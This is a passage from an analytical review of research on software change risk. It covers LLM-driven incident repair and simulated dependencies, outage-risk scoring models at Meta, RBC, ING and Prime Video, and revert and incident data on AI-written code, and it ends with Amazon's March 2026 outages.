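The first row shows the danger of giving a model unrestricted control of a live system, although the model was only about as capable as GPT-4, and a current one might make better choices. Restricting the model to five kinds of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm (11.4 of 20.4 percentage points), and a company can do that without building a simulator.

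The gain from the simulation and the review step is harder to judge. GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a person, but the researchers don't describe any reviewers, and an average recovery time of 61 seconds leaves little time for human review. The threshold results are also difficult to reconcile, because lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the recovery rate to 94% in one experiment, while removing it altogether lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points in another.

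The test was also much easier than a real incident. The graph was known, and none of the injected faults produced a plausible but wrong value. GuardedAct received a diagnosis that was good enough to identify the faulty service, so the recovery rates measure how well it chose a repair, not how well it found the cause. If the diagnosis named the wrong service, the system could still run a useless action that looked harmless in the simulation.

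### A language model in place of a missing dependency

Simulated services are also useful before a release. Testing invoicing requires something that answers its requests for orders, but running the real orders service with its database may be slow or expensive. Teams often use a stand-in that replays recorded answers, but it works only for requests similar to those in the recording. In Sock Shop, a demonstration shop, the payment service declines charges above $100. If the recording contains only approved payments, the stand-in will also approve a test charge of $100.01.

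In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) replaced the recording with a language model that generates each response when the request arrives. The model can read the dependency's source code, the code that calls it and a summary of past traffic. Its input also includes earlier requests from the same test, so it can respond correctly when a test adds an item to a cart and then retrieves the cart's contents. For the charge of $100.01, it finds the limit in the source code and declines the payment.

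Zhang compared the answers with those of the real services in 110 test scenarios from three small systems. An answer counted as right only if it had the correct form and acceptable values.

| Stand-in | Correct form | Correct form and values |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 11% | 0% |
| Best conventional method, given real recorded answers | 37% | 7% |
| MIRAGE without the dependency's source code | 33% | 18% |
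| MIRAGE with the source code | 99% | 93% |

The conventional methods were at a disadvantage because Zhang chose many scenarios that are rare in normal traffic, such as errors and boundary cases, and most of the recordings lacked the contents of the answers. Comparing the two versions of MIRAGE is therefore more instructive. Two stronger models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, retried 90 scenarios that the original model had failed when it lacked the source code, and together fixed only 11. Giving the original model one example answer for each address, with the changing values removed, raised the share of answers with the correct form from 33% to 77%. This directly supports the argument about the two shops with identical repositories.

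Even with the source code, the stand-in made mistakes that a tester could easily overlook. In 20 of 330 runs, its answers had the correct form but a wrong value, such as an outdated expiry time for a payment token or a currency conversion that was off by a fraction of a cent. Without the code, it did badly on the user accounts in Sock Shop, which depend on stored data it couldn't see. The results hardly varied between repeated runs, so rerunning a test would seldom expose an error.

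In a separate check, eight complete tests of an order service had the same outcomes with MIRAGE as with the real dependencies. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a stand-in that agreed on only 70% of tests would still match all eight about 6% of the time. Zhang didn't test rate limits or transactions across several services, and the measure ignores response times. MIRAGE takes at least 1.5 seconds per request, so it can't reproduce timing that a caller may depend on.

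A stand-in of this kind could help the invoicing team in the invented shop if it reads the new orders code. It would return 4990 for the lamp, and a test that checks the invoice total would fail. With last month's code, it would return 49.90, and the test would pass. The orders team would gain less, because MIRAGE imitates the programs that a service calls, while the change to "amount" harms programs that receive data from orders.

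## Models that score the outage risk of real changes

A company that releases thousands of changes a day can't test each one against a simulated copy of its systems, so some companies use a statistical model to choose which changes need a closer look. The model learns from the company's past changes, some of which caused incidents, and gives each new change a score that should be higher the more likely the change is to cause an incident. *KG-Commit* (2026) traces the idea back to risk models that Mockus and Weiss published in 2000.

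Scoring outage risk is a narrower task than change impact analysis. It produces one number for the whole change, whereas the model that Su and colleagues trained lists the components likely to break.

### An invented example with 10,000 changes

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and 50 of them cause incidents, a base rate of 0.5%. A model flags 500 changes for extra review, including 20 of the 50 harmful ones.

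| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 480 | 500 | 4% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,470 | 9,500 | 0.32% |
| All changes | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

Precision is only 4%, but that is eight times the base rate. If the senior engineers have time to examine 500 changes closely, they will see 20 harmful ones by reviewing changes flagged by the model, compared with two or three by choosing at random. They still have to find the fault in each harmful change themselves.

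The same model can't show that a change is safe. An unflagged change still has about a 1 in 317 chance of causing an incident, compared with 1 in 200 for all changes, and unflagged changes cause 30 of the year's 50 incidents. That number might be higher if the company stopped reviewing unflagged changes, because the model learned only from changes that people had reviewed.

Overall accuracy is misleading when harmful changes are so rare. This model classifies 94.9% of changes correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would reach 99.5%.

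### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta used to stop most releases during holidays and major events, a practice called a code freeze. To let safer changes through, it built the Diff Risk Score. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the early versions. The first model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a change, such as the number of files, the author's experience and earlier outages linked to those files. It couldn't analyze the code itself, so it could flag an edit to a comment because the file had once been involved in an outage.

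Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, use a version built on Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. Meta trains the model further on past changes, with the label 1 for those that caused an outage and 0 for the rest.
2. For a new change, software puts the description and the edited code into a fixed prompt that asks for a single character, 0 or 1.
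3. The model computes a raw score for each of the two answers, and the software converts these scores into one risk value between 0 and 1.
4. Each team chooses a threshold above which it blocks a change or asks for more review or tests.

The usual conversion, for raw scores *z*₀ and *z*₁, is

risk = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₀ + e^*z*₁).

If *z*₀ is 3 and *z*₁ is 1, the value is about 0.12. The answer alone would be 0 both for this change and for one with a value of 0.45, so it couldn't be used to rank them.

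The model's value isn't the actual probability of an outage. For the 2024 version, the researchers removed harmless training examples until one in six of the remaining examples was harmful, but only about one in 600 changes in the test period caused an outage. If the model's values were accurate for the training mix, a value of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of about 0.8%.

As evidence of accuracy, Liu and colleagues cite the 2024 result that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches over 40% of outages. Abreu and colleagues obtained that result with a smaller language model on 181,052 changes from the summer and early autumn of 2023, of which 305 caused outages. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their results for that model.

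| Changes flagged | Outages caught, logistic regression | Outages caught, language model | Flagged changes that caused an outage | Outages from unflagged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 0.88% | 225 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.71% | 176 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 0.30% | 35 |

When the model flagged 10% of changes, only one flagged change in 140 was harmful. Even when it flagged half of all changes, the other half caused 35 outages.

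This is fairly strong evidence for the ranking, because the test changes came after the training changes and experts at Meta identified the cause of each outage by hand. In a second organisation at Meta, the same model caught 39.4% of outages at the 10% setting, compared with 26.3% for the logistic regression used there. Training on outage records seems to have mattered most. Without it, the same language model with a simple classifier on top caught 22.6%.

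### Attention weights as an explanation

Engineers who receive a warning want to know why. Meta's review tool already lists some reasons, such as a test plan only two characters long or past outages caused by files in the same folder. For the language model's part of the score, it could show only that the content of the change looked risky.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve on this with attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each fragment of the prompt when answering. They averaged the weights over all attention heads in the last layer and combined them into scores for lines, then for blocks of neighbouring edits. The tool highlights the highest-scoring blocks.

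The researchers tested the highlights on changes that had caused outages and in which experts had marked the responsible lines. The top two blocks contained at least one marked line in 53.85% of the changes, and an engineer had to read 26% of the changed lines on average. The 53.85% measures only where the highlights fell, not the accuracy of the risk score, because all the changes in this test were harmful.

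Liu and colleagues don't state how many changes they used. Most of their percentages are consistent with 26 changes, and a result of 14 out of 26 would have a margin of error from about 35% to 71%. They also didn't compare the highlights with a simple rule such as marking the two largest blocks. That rule might do well, because a block's score is the sum of its 20 highest-scoring lines, so larger blocks tend to score higher.

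More fundamentally, attention weights may not explain the score at all. A line can attract attention because it lowers the score, as a new safety check might, and the tool would highlight it just like a line that raises the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the weights reveal how the model reached its score. Removing the highlighted lines and recalculating the score would be a more direct test. Of 55 engineers' reactions to the tool, 48 were negative, with complaints about highlighted test files and standard code, though annoyed people are probably more likely to respond. *ReDef* (2025) similarly questions whether language models that predict defects capture what a change does or rely on surface patterns in its text.

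Highlights also can't show which other service will break. In the invented shop, the best possible highlight for the switch from euros to cents would mark the line that defines "amount". The orders team already knows about that line because it has just edited it, but it doesn't have a list of the programs that use the value.

### SENTRY and the questionnaires it would replace

At many financial institutions, the person who requests a change fills in a risk questionnaire. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as subjective and easy to game. At the Royal Bank of Canada, where the researchers built their system, reviewing a change took 10 minutes on average and involved about four approvers, who might have to look up dependencies and past incidents in several tools. The researchers don't explain how they measured this or whether each approver spent 10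 minutes. The figures describe the existing process, so they don't show that SENTRY saves time.

SENTRY uses 28 inputs, including the type of change, the application's importance to the bank, its number of dependencies and its recent incidents. One input comes from the written plans for the change:

1. The system searches for the 100 most similar past changes, both by meaning and by shared words.
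2. It gives each one a similarity score of 0.4/(60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6/(60 + rank by words).
3. It multiplies this score by points for the severity of any incident that the past change caused, and adds up the results.

A past change that ranks first by meaning and fourth by words has a similarity score of 0.4/61 + 0.6/64, or about 0.016. If it caused no incident, it adds nothing to the total.

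XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, then uses the 28 inputs to rate the change's risk as low, medium or high. It also shows how much each input raised or lowered the result. An approver can see that the number of dependencies contributed to a high rating, but not which dependent system is at risk.

The researchers rejected language models as scorers partly because the same request can produce different answers, which an auditor wouldn't accept. Meta's method largely avoids this problem by using the model's raw scores instead of a randomly chosen answer, but it doesn't make the reasons for a score easier to trace.

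In a test on 203 changes, SENTRY gave a medium or high rating to 22 (63%) of the 35 that had caused major incidents. The questionnaires had caught about 20%. SENTRY also raised 18 false alarms, so its precision was 55%. Its accuracy was 85%, but rating every change as low would have been 83% accurate.

Precision would be far lower in daily use, where harmful changes are much rarer than the 17% in the test. The bank recorded about 183 harmful changes in five and a half years, or 33 a year. Large financial institutions make hundreds of thousands of changes a year, according to the paper. If the bank made 200,000 a year, a model with the test's error rates would catch about 21 of the 33 harmful ones and raise about 21,000 false alarms. The actual number of false alarms may be lower, because the harmless changes in the test included some that had caused minor incidents and probably looked riskier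 than average.

The tripling in recall is promising, but it is based on only 35 cases. The paper describes a date filter for the text search but not for the other inputs, so a change's incident count might include the incident that the change caused. Arulpragasam and colleagues present SENTRY as support for reviewers and don't let it approve changes.

### Which features carried the prediction at ING

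In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied about 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING made in one year. About 2.4% were linked to incidents in the two highest priority classes. European rules require banks to assess and approve changes in a way that auditors can follow, so the researchers also chose decision-tree models. They trained the models on the first eight months of changes, set the thresholds on the next two and tested on the last two.

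In LightGBM, the model they preferred, the words in the change's description influenced the prediction most, followed by the name of the machine or application, the team assigned to the work and the team that supports that machine or application. Most of the factors in the bank's existing scoring rules, such as the complexity of the deployment, were not among the 15 most influential.

These features can identify a risky area, but they don't explain why a failure happened. Kapel and colleagues point out that a team may look risky because it takes on harder work or reports more of its faults. Their method of ranking the features measures how much each one changes the risk score, not whether it causes incidents.

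| Model | Precision | "Weighted recall" | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 4% | 56% | 0.55 |
| HGBC | 2% | 86% | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 5% | 89% | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 2% | 91% | 0.67 |
| LightGBM with team records | 4% | 93% | 0.60 |

AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful change above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last row covers only the changes for which the bank had team data.

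Kapel and colleagues prefer LightGBM because of its weighted recall, which they interpret as the share of relevant cases found. But their formula weights recall for harmful and harmless changes by the size of each group, which makes it equal to overall accuracy. If the test months were typical, a model that flagged no changes would have scored 97.6%.

LightGBM performs poorly without team records. Its 91% accuracy on the 30,000 test changes leaves about 2,700 errors, and its 2% precision means 49 false alarms for every harmful change caught. It therefore caught at most about 55 of the roughly 720 harmful changes. Picking changes at random would be at least as precise. XGBoost's AUC of 0.71 is better evidence that the bank's records contain some warning signs. The researchers recommend using the scores to rank changes, since engineers would learn to ignore alerts after a long series of false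 alarms.

### Much higher precision at Prime Video

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, use an XGBoost model to predict which changes at Amazon's streaming service will cause incidents. The model uses features of the edit and the files it touches, such as code complexity and style violations. They used 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not, and report a precision of 93% and a recall of 79%.

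The test was probably too easy. The researchers split the data at random instead of by date, so changes from the same package could appear in both the training and the test data. They also took the harmful changes from the 40 packages with the most incident-related reviews, but don't say whether the harmless ones came from the same packages. The model may have learned to recognise packages. Even on this test, about one in 90 of the changes the model didn't flag was harmful.

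The study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general language model from 2025, with six labelled examples in the prompt. It caught 78% of the harmful changes, and 16% of the changes it flagged were harmful, about three times the base rate of 5%. For its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, that precision was 14%. A current model might do better.

Complexity predicted incidents better than the number of edited lines did. This makes sense for many faults, but switching from euros to cents adds no complexity, so a model that relies on complexity could easily give that change a low score.

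### What companies do with the scores

A risk score can be useful during a code freeze even if it can't guarantee that any single change is safe, because the alternative is to block every change. Meta (2025) credits the Diff Risk Score with helping it end major code freezes.

The best evidence that risk scores improve attention to risky changes is a randomised trial from July 2026 by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. It covered 15,794 changes at Meta, all among the riskiest 5%. For a random half, the review tool assigned an extra reviewer and prompted authors for a reason if they tried to release the change without approval from a recommended reviewer. These changes received 6% more comments, and their authors abandoned them 13% more often. The share whose final version fell below the risk threshold was nearly 10% higher,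 while the time to process a change was less than 0.5% longer.

The researchers didn't report outages, and the trial was probably too small to detect a difference. At the rate in the 2024 test, each half would have had about 70 outages, so a 10% reduction would have meant seven fewer. A lower score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because authors may rewrite a change in ways that lower its score but not its risk.

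Meta now also uses the score as one of several checks that decide which changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes handled by this system cause production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. They don't present this as a causal estimate, since the system selects low-risk changes. In the 2024 test, the lower-scoring half of changes already had about one eighth the outage rate of the other half, although people reviewed both halves the same way.

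### What past incidents leave out

A model trained on past incidents has few relevant examples to learn from when a kind of change is new. If the invented shop has never changed a unit before, a search for similar changes may find only harmless renamings. History also goes out of date, and Kurup and colleagues left it out of their model partly because Prime Video's services change so often.

The labels can also be wrong. In ING's data, a change counts as harmful only if an incident ticket lists it as the cause, and engineers busy restoring a service may not record that. At Prime Video, not every faulty change gets an incident report. Many researchers instead use an algorithm called SZZ, which starts from a repair and searches for the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. This can fail badly when a change to one system causes a fault in another. If the invoicing team repairs its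 bills by dividing "amount" by 100, SZZ will identify an old change to invoicing as the cause, and the orders change that actually caused the fault will be labelled harmless.

*KG-Commit* points out that labels also arrive late. If nobody notices the error in the nightly report for three months, a model trained in the meantime is trained on data that labels the switch to cents as safe.

Acting on the scores also distorts the training data. When a reviewer repairs a flagged change, no incident follows, and the change enters the next training set as harmless. Unless the company records such repairs, the model can gradually stop flagging patterns it used to detect correctly.

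The shift to AI-written code affects how to interpret the features these models use. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the increase to AI agents. The author's experience with a file means something different when an agent wrote the edit. A short test plan used to suggest carelessness, but an agent can write a long one in seconds without testing anything more thoroughly. Kurup and colleagues argue that their features still apply to AI-written code because they describe the change regardless of its author. A program can calculate them in the same way, but they may no longer predict incidents equally well, and the study didn't test this.

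As the number of changes grows, the model can flag more than engineers have time to examine, even if it stays equally accurate. According to *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by April 2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. If the invented company's changes increased as much, it would make 140,000 a year, and flagging the riskiest 5% would give its engineers 7,000 to examine. If they still had time for only 500, they could examine fewer than four of every thousand changes the company made.

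## Production data and surveys on AI-written code

Several companies now have a year or more of records on what happened to AI-written code after its release. In the two most careful studies of these records, the share of changes that teams had to undo did not rise with AI use. Yet most managers in recent surveys report more failures in production. Both findings can be right, because a company that releases twice as many changes at the same failure rate has twice as many failures. Neither the studies nor the surveys show how often the failures occur in dependent services.

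### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's work before and after they first used AI tools, with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a control for company-wide trends.

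The study's main measure of failure is the revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than before, but estimates per developer at April 2026 levels of AI use show that their number grew.

| Type of pull request | Number per developer, compared with no AI use |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
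| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |

The growth in bug fixes is harder to interpret, because developers may have been clearing up old defects or AI may have introduced new ones. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that these authors were simply busier. However, the check covers only fixes by the same author in the same repository. If the orders team in the invented shop broke invoicing and the invoicing team repaired it, the repair wouldn't count.

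Teams may also have become less inclined to revert a change when an agent can write a repair in minutes. That would slow the growth in reverts and speed up the growth in fixes, which fits the table, though other explanations fit it too.

After the announcement, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. The label on a revert shows who wrote the revert, not who wrote the code it removed, so this result doesn't mean that teams undid AI-written code less often. The study is therefore good evidence that reverts didn't become more common as AI use spread, but it can't be used to compare the failure rates of AI-written and human-written code. He et al. also had no incident records, and they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

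The company may be an unusually easy case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and most of the gain came from newer code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, where forgotten dependents are probably more common. Results also vary between companies. DX, which sells analytics on developers' work, reports that at many organisations the share of changes that fail, for which the benchmark is 4%, now moves up or down by three percentage points.

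### Fewer reverts but more failed builds at Google

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI-written and human-written C++ at Google. The study used records, made as the code was written, of whether a person or an AI tool produced each piece. The data cover 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026.

| Outcome | AI-written changes compared with human-written ones |
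|---|---|
| Review comments that had to be resolved before merging | 1.92 times |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times |
| Errors found by tools that watch the program run | About 1.3 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

Tran and colleagues conclude that reviewers and automated checks catch the serious errors before deployment or immediately afterwards. If so, the low revert rate for AI-written code depends on a good deal of extra human work, and a company that cut back on review couldn't count on the same result.

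The ratios also don't adjust for differences between the changes. The median AI-written change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written changes, which should make failures more likely. But AI-written changes also had a larger share of new code (83%, compared with 60%). Other programs don't yet depend on a new function, so adding one is less likely to break them than editing an existing one. The lower revert rate might therefore reflect the kind of work the AI tools did rather than how well they did it.

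The paper also finds more "interface and coupling" problems in AI-written code, but almost 99% of them are warnings about header files, which C++ programs use to share definitions. They therefore provide little evidence about contracts between services. The results on resource use are more relevant. Over the year, memory use grew about 8% more in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by people, and computing cost grew about 5% more. Few teams would revert a change because of these increases, but they could affect programs that rely on a service's speed under load.

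### Open-source projects

Studies of public code also find no clear disadvantage for AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* compared how often pull requests by agents and by people introduced bugs that later needed fixing. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source (2026)* took bug fixes made by people and checked who had last edited the same file. If an agent had made 30% of a project's commits and its code was as buggy as everyone else's, it would be the last editor in about 30% of cases. Claude Code was the last editor only a third as often as expected, and two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56 times as often. This is weak evidence that agents write safer code, because people may mainly fix the files they work on themselves, and the measure leaves out every bug that an agent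 fixed.

Among open-source results, the closest to a measure of downstream effects is the rate of breaking changes, which can make programs that use the code fail. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers (2026)* found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by agents and in 7.40% of 36,991 by people. The study did not measure how many dependent programs actually failed. Agents would also have a low rate if they mostly added new code, since additions are less likely to break existing programs.

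### Three times as many incidents per pull request

The most alarming logged figures come from Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters, monthly incidents were 57.9% higher and bugs per pull request were 28.7% higher.

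The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If a single team's monthly incidents rose by 58% and its incidents per pull request more than tripled, its pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But Faros reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16%.

Averaging percentages across teams could produce such a mismatch. Suppose one team has 10 incidents in both periods while its pull requests drop from 100 to 20, and another goes from 10 incidents to 20 while its pull requests rise from 100 to 200. Incidents per pull request rise by 400% in the first team and stay the same in the second, for an average increase of 200%. Averaged the same way, incidents rise by 50% and pull requests by 10%, much as in the report. But if the two teams are pooled, incidents per pull request rise by only 36%. Faros doesn't explain how it combined the teams, so the 242.7% may come largely from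 a few teams that merged very little.

The report also has no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. A team's quarters of high AI use probably came after its quarters of low use, so better incident tracking or a growing product could explain part of the increase. The report includes only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so it leaves out those that didn't change.

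The increase in bugs may largely reflect larger changes. The average pull request grew by 51%, so a 29% rise in bugs per pull request corresponds to about 15% fewer bugs per changed line. Incidents per changed line would still have more than doubled. Faros plans to examine in future editions whether pull request size explains the decline in quality.

In contrast, another vendor, Opsera (2026), which sells software for managing releases, reports that AI reduces the number of bugs that escape testing. Its analysis covers data from over 250,000 developers, but it gives no figure for the reduction. It also reports 15–18% more security vulnerabilities per line in AI-written code.

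### Surveys of production failures

Vendors of tools that detect or prevent failures also published three surveys in 2026: New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report*, Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* and a survey for Undo that Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *AI code causes real world production outages*.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | Monitoring of running systems | Technology leaders | 78% report more incidents when AI-written code ships |
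| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July and August | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the last six months |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, March | 89% had an AI-related production incident |

These are percentages of people or organisations, not of changes. New Relic obscures this difference by putting "78% more incidents" above text that says 78% of respondents report more incidents. The figure would still be 78% if each of those respondents had seen only one extra incident in a year.

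Knowing whether an organisation had at least one incident tells us very little about how risky its code is. In Meta's test on changes from 2023, about one change in 600 caused an outage. At that rate, a company has an 81% chance of at least one outage in 1,000 changes (1 − (599/600)^1000). We would therefore expect Undo's 81% if each respondent's company had released 1,000 AI-written changes in six months and these were as risky as Meta's changes in 2023. Large companies release far more than that. For comparison, a survey would have to include the same question about human-written code, and the figure would probably also be close to 100%.

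Managers' impressions can also conflict with records. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, leaders surveyed by New Relic rate AI-written code as better than their own engineers' code at review. At Google, reviewers raised nearly twice as many blocking objections to AI-written changes, partly because these changes were larger. Help Net Security also repeats New Relic's claim that AI-written code causes close to twice as many critical problems in running systems, but gives no supporting counts.

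DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, has no debugging or monitoring product to promote, although Google does sell AI models. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but lower stability, meaning roughly that releases failed or needed urgent repairs more often. The previous year's estimate was 7.2% lower stability for every 25% increase in AI adoption, according to Encore (2026). Unlike the vendors' surveys, DORA's compares heavier and lighter users of AI, but it still relies on their own assessments, and the heavier users may differ in other ways.

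DORA's latest report, from 2026, covers the return on investment in AI. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), it warns that productivity often dips at first, partly because engineers need extra time to check AI-written code. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) says the report also cites a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These figures match those from Faros so closely that they are probably the same data rather than independent confirmation. The report's financial model also has the share of failed changes rising from 5% to 6% after adoption, which may be an assumption rather than a measurement.

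### Failure rate and number of failures

Even a small rise in the failure rate matters much more if the number of changes doubles.

| | Changes | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Twice the changes, same rate | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Twice the changes, DORA's higher rate | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| Twice the changes, same number of failures | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |

In the second row, an analyst would be correct to report that quality hasn't changed, even though incidents have doubled. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the share of reverts fell slightly, so the number of reverts a month grew by a somewhat smaller factor.

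If the orders team in the invented shop releases twice as often and each release is as likely as before to break invoicing, the invoicing team has twice as many failures to repair, even though it hasn't changed anything itself. AI would have to halve the failure rate per release to keep the number of failures constant, and none of the company data suggest an improvement that large.

Some failures could grow faster than the number of changes, because they occur only when two changes clash. For example, one team might rename a field on the same day that another team starts to read it. Ten changes in a day form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so if every pair were equally likely to clash, doubling the number of changes would roughly quadruple the clashes.

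The extra volume is spread unevenly. CircleCI (2026), which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, counted 59% more runs a day on average in September 2025 than a year earlier, but only 4% more for the median team. So the average failure rate across an industry could stay flat while a minority of companies had far more failures than before.

### What reverts and incident records leave out

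A revert requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to the change and decide that undoing the change is the best repair. These steps are easiest when the fault appears in the changed service within minutes. The error in the shop's nightly report appears hours later, in another team's program. The data team might fix it by dividing by 100 there, which would leave the orders team's revert rate unchanged.

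Reverts and failure rates also don't measure severity. A misspelled label and an outage can each count as one failure. After Amazon's recent outages, Fortune (2026) noted that a single bad deployment at such a company can affect millions of customers.

AI may also get the easier work. If engineers keep the changes they consider most dangerous for themselves, AI-written code will look safer than it is. Controlling for the size of a change, as He and colleagues did in some of their comparisons, doesn't solve this problem, because a change of only a few lines, such as switching "amount" from euros to cents, can still break other systems.

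Incident records rarely show who or what wrote the faulty code. People and AI tools often edit the same code, and *Debt Behind the AI Boom (2026)* points out that developers don't always disclose AI use. Even the careful records in the study by He and colleagues are inconsistent, since 36 of the 113 developers with no logged use of AI tools had opened at least one pull request with the company's AI label.

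Without such records, survey respondents have to judge for themselves whether an incident was "linked to" AI. That link becomes almost meaningless as AI use grows. At the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests, so even if its code were as safe as human-written code, about 90% of the failures caused by pull requests would involve AI.

### No separate count for dependent services

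None of these studies separates failures in dependent services from failures in general, and there may be no published study that does. A company would need that breakdown to judge how well AI-written changes avoid breaking other systems. The closest result comes from a New Relic survey in which integration failures affected roughly three in ten organisations within six months, according to Help Net Security. But that figure doesn't show how many changes those organisations made or how many failures human-written code caused.

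To measure how often AI-written changes damage other services, a company would have to record who or what wrote each change, which change caused each incident, and which service was damaged. It could then count the incidents that damaged a service other than the one changed, and compare AI-written with human-written changes of similar size, age and purpose.

Only a large company could determine within a reasonable time whether AI-written changes cause outages in other services more often than human-written ones. If one change in 600 causes an outage, as in Meta's test, and a quarter of these outages occur in another service, then one change in 2,400 causes an outage in another service. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% higher rate for AI-written code, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 190,000 changes of each kind. For a 20% higher rate, it would need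 about a million of each. Google has enough changes and knows which ones AI wrote, and experts at Meta have traced outages to the changes that caused them, but neither company's study combines the two kinds of record.

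## Case reports of outages and of large delegated changes

Reports on individual cases sometimes show how a particular failure began or spread, which company-wide failure counts don't. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, partly because unusual cases get more publicity.

News coverage can exaggerate how often AI is involved in outages. Suppose AI tools play a part in half of all outages, and newspapers report one in ten of those but only one in a hundred of the others. Out of 2,000 outages, readers would hear about 100 that involve AI and 10 that don't, so 91% of the outages they know about would involve AI. Successes are also more likely to be publicized than failures, because an engineer whose agents fail to translate a large program will probably abandon the attempt and never write about it. Many of the accounts come from companies with something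 to sell. Amazon sells the coding agent that newspapers linked to one of its outages, and Anthropic owns the program in the best-known success.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed a software deployment. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site within a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

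Amazon then called its engineers to a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company hadn't yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg adds that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the newspaper had seen both versions.

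Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error affect more than it should have.

The note and Amazon's reply are mostly compatible. The note covered several months, while the reply covered about a week. "AI-assisted" is also a broader term than "AI-written". If an engineer asks a chatbot which setting to change and then changes it by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's phrase "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because Amazon itself said that an AI tool supplied the wrong advice. A person reading the same wiki could have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed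 how old the page was.

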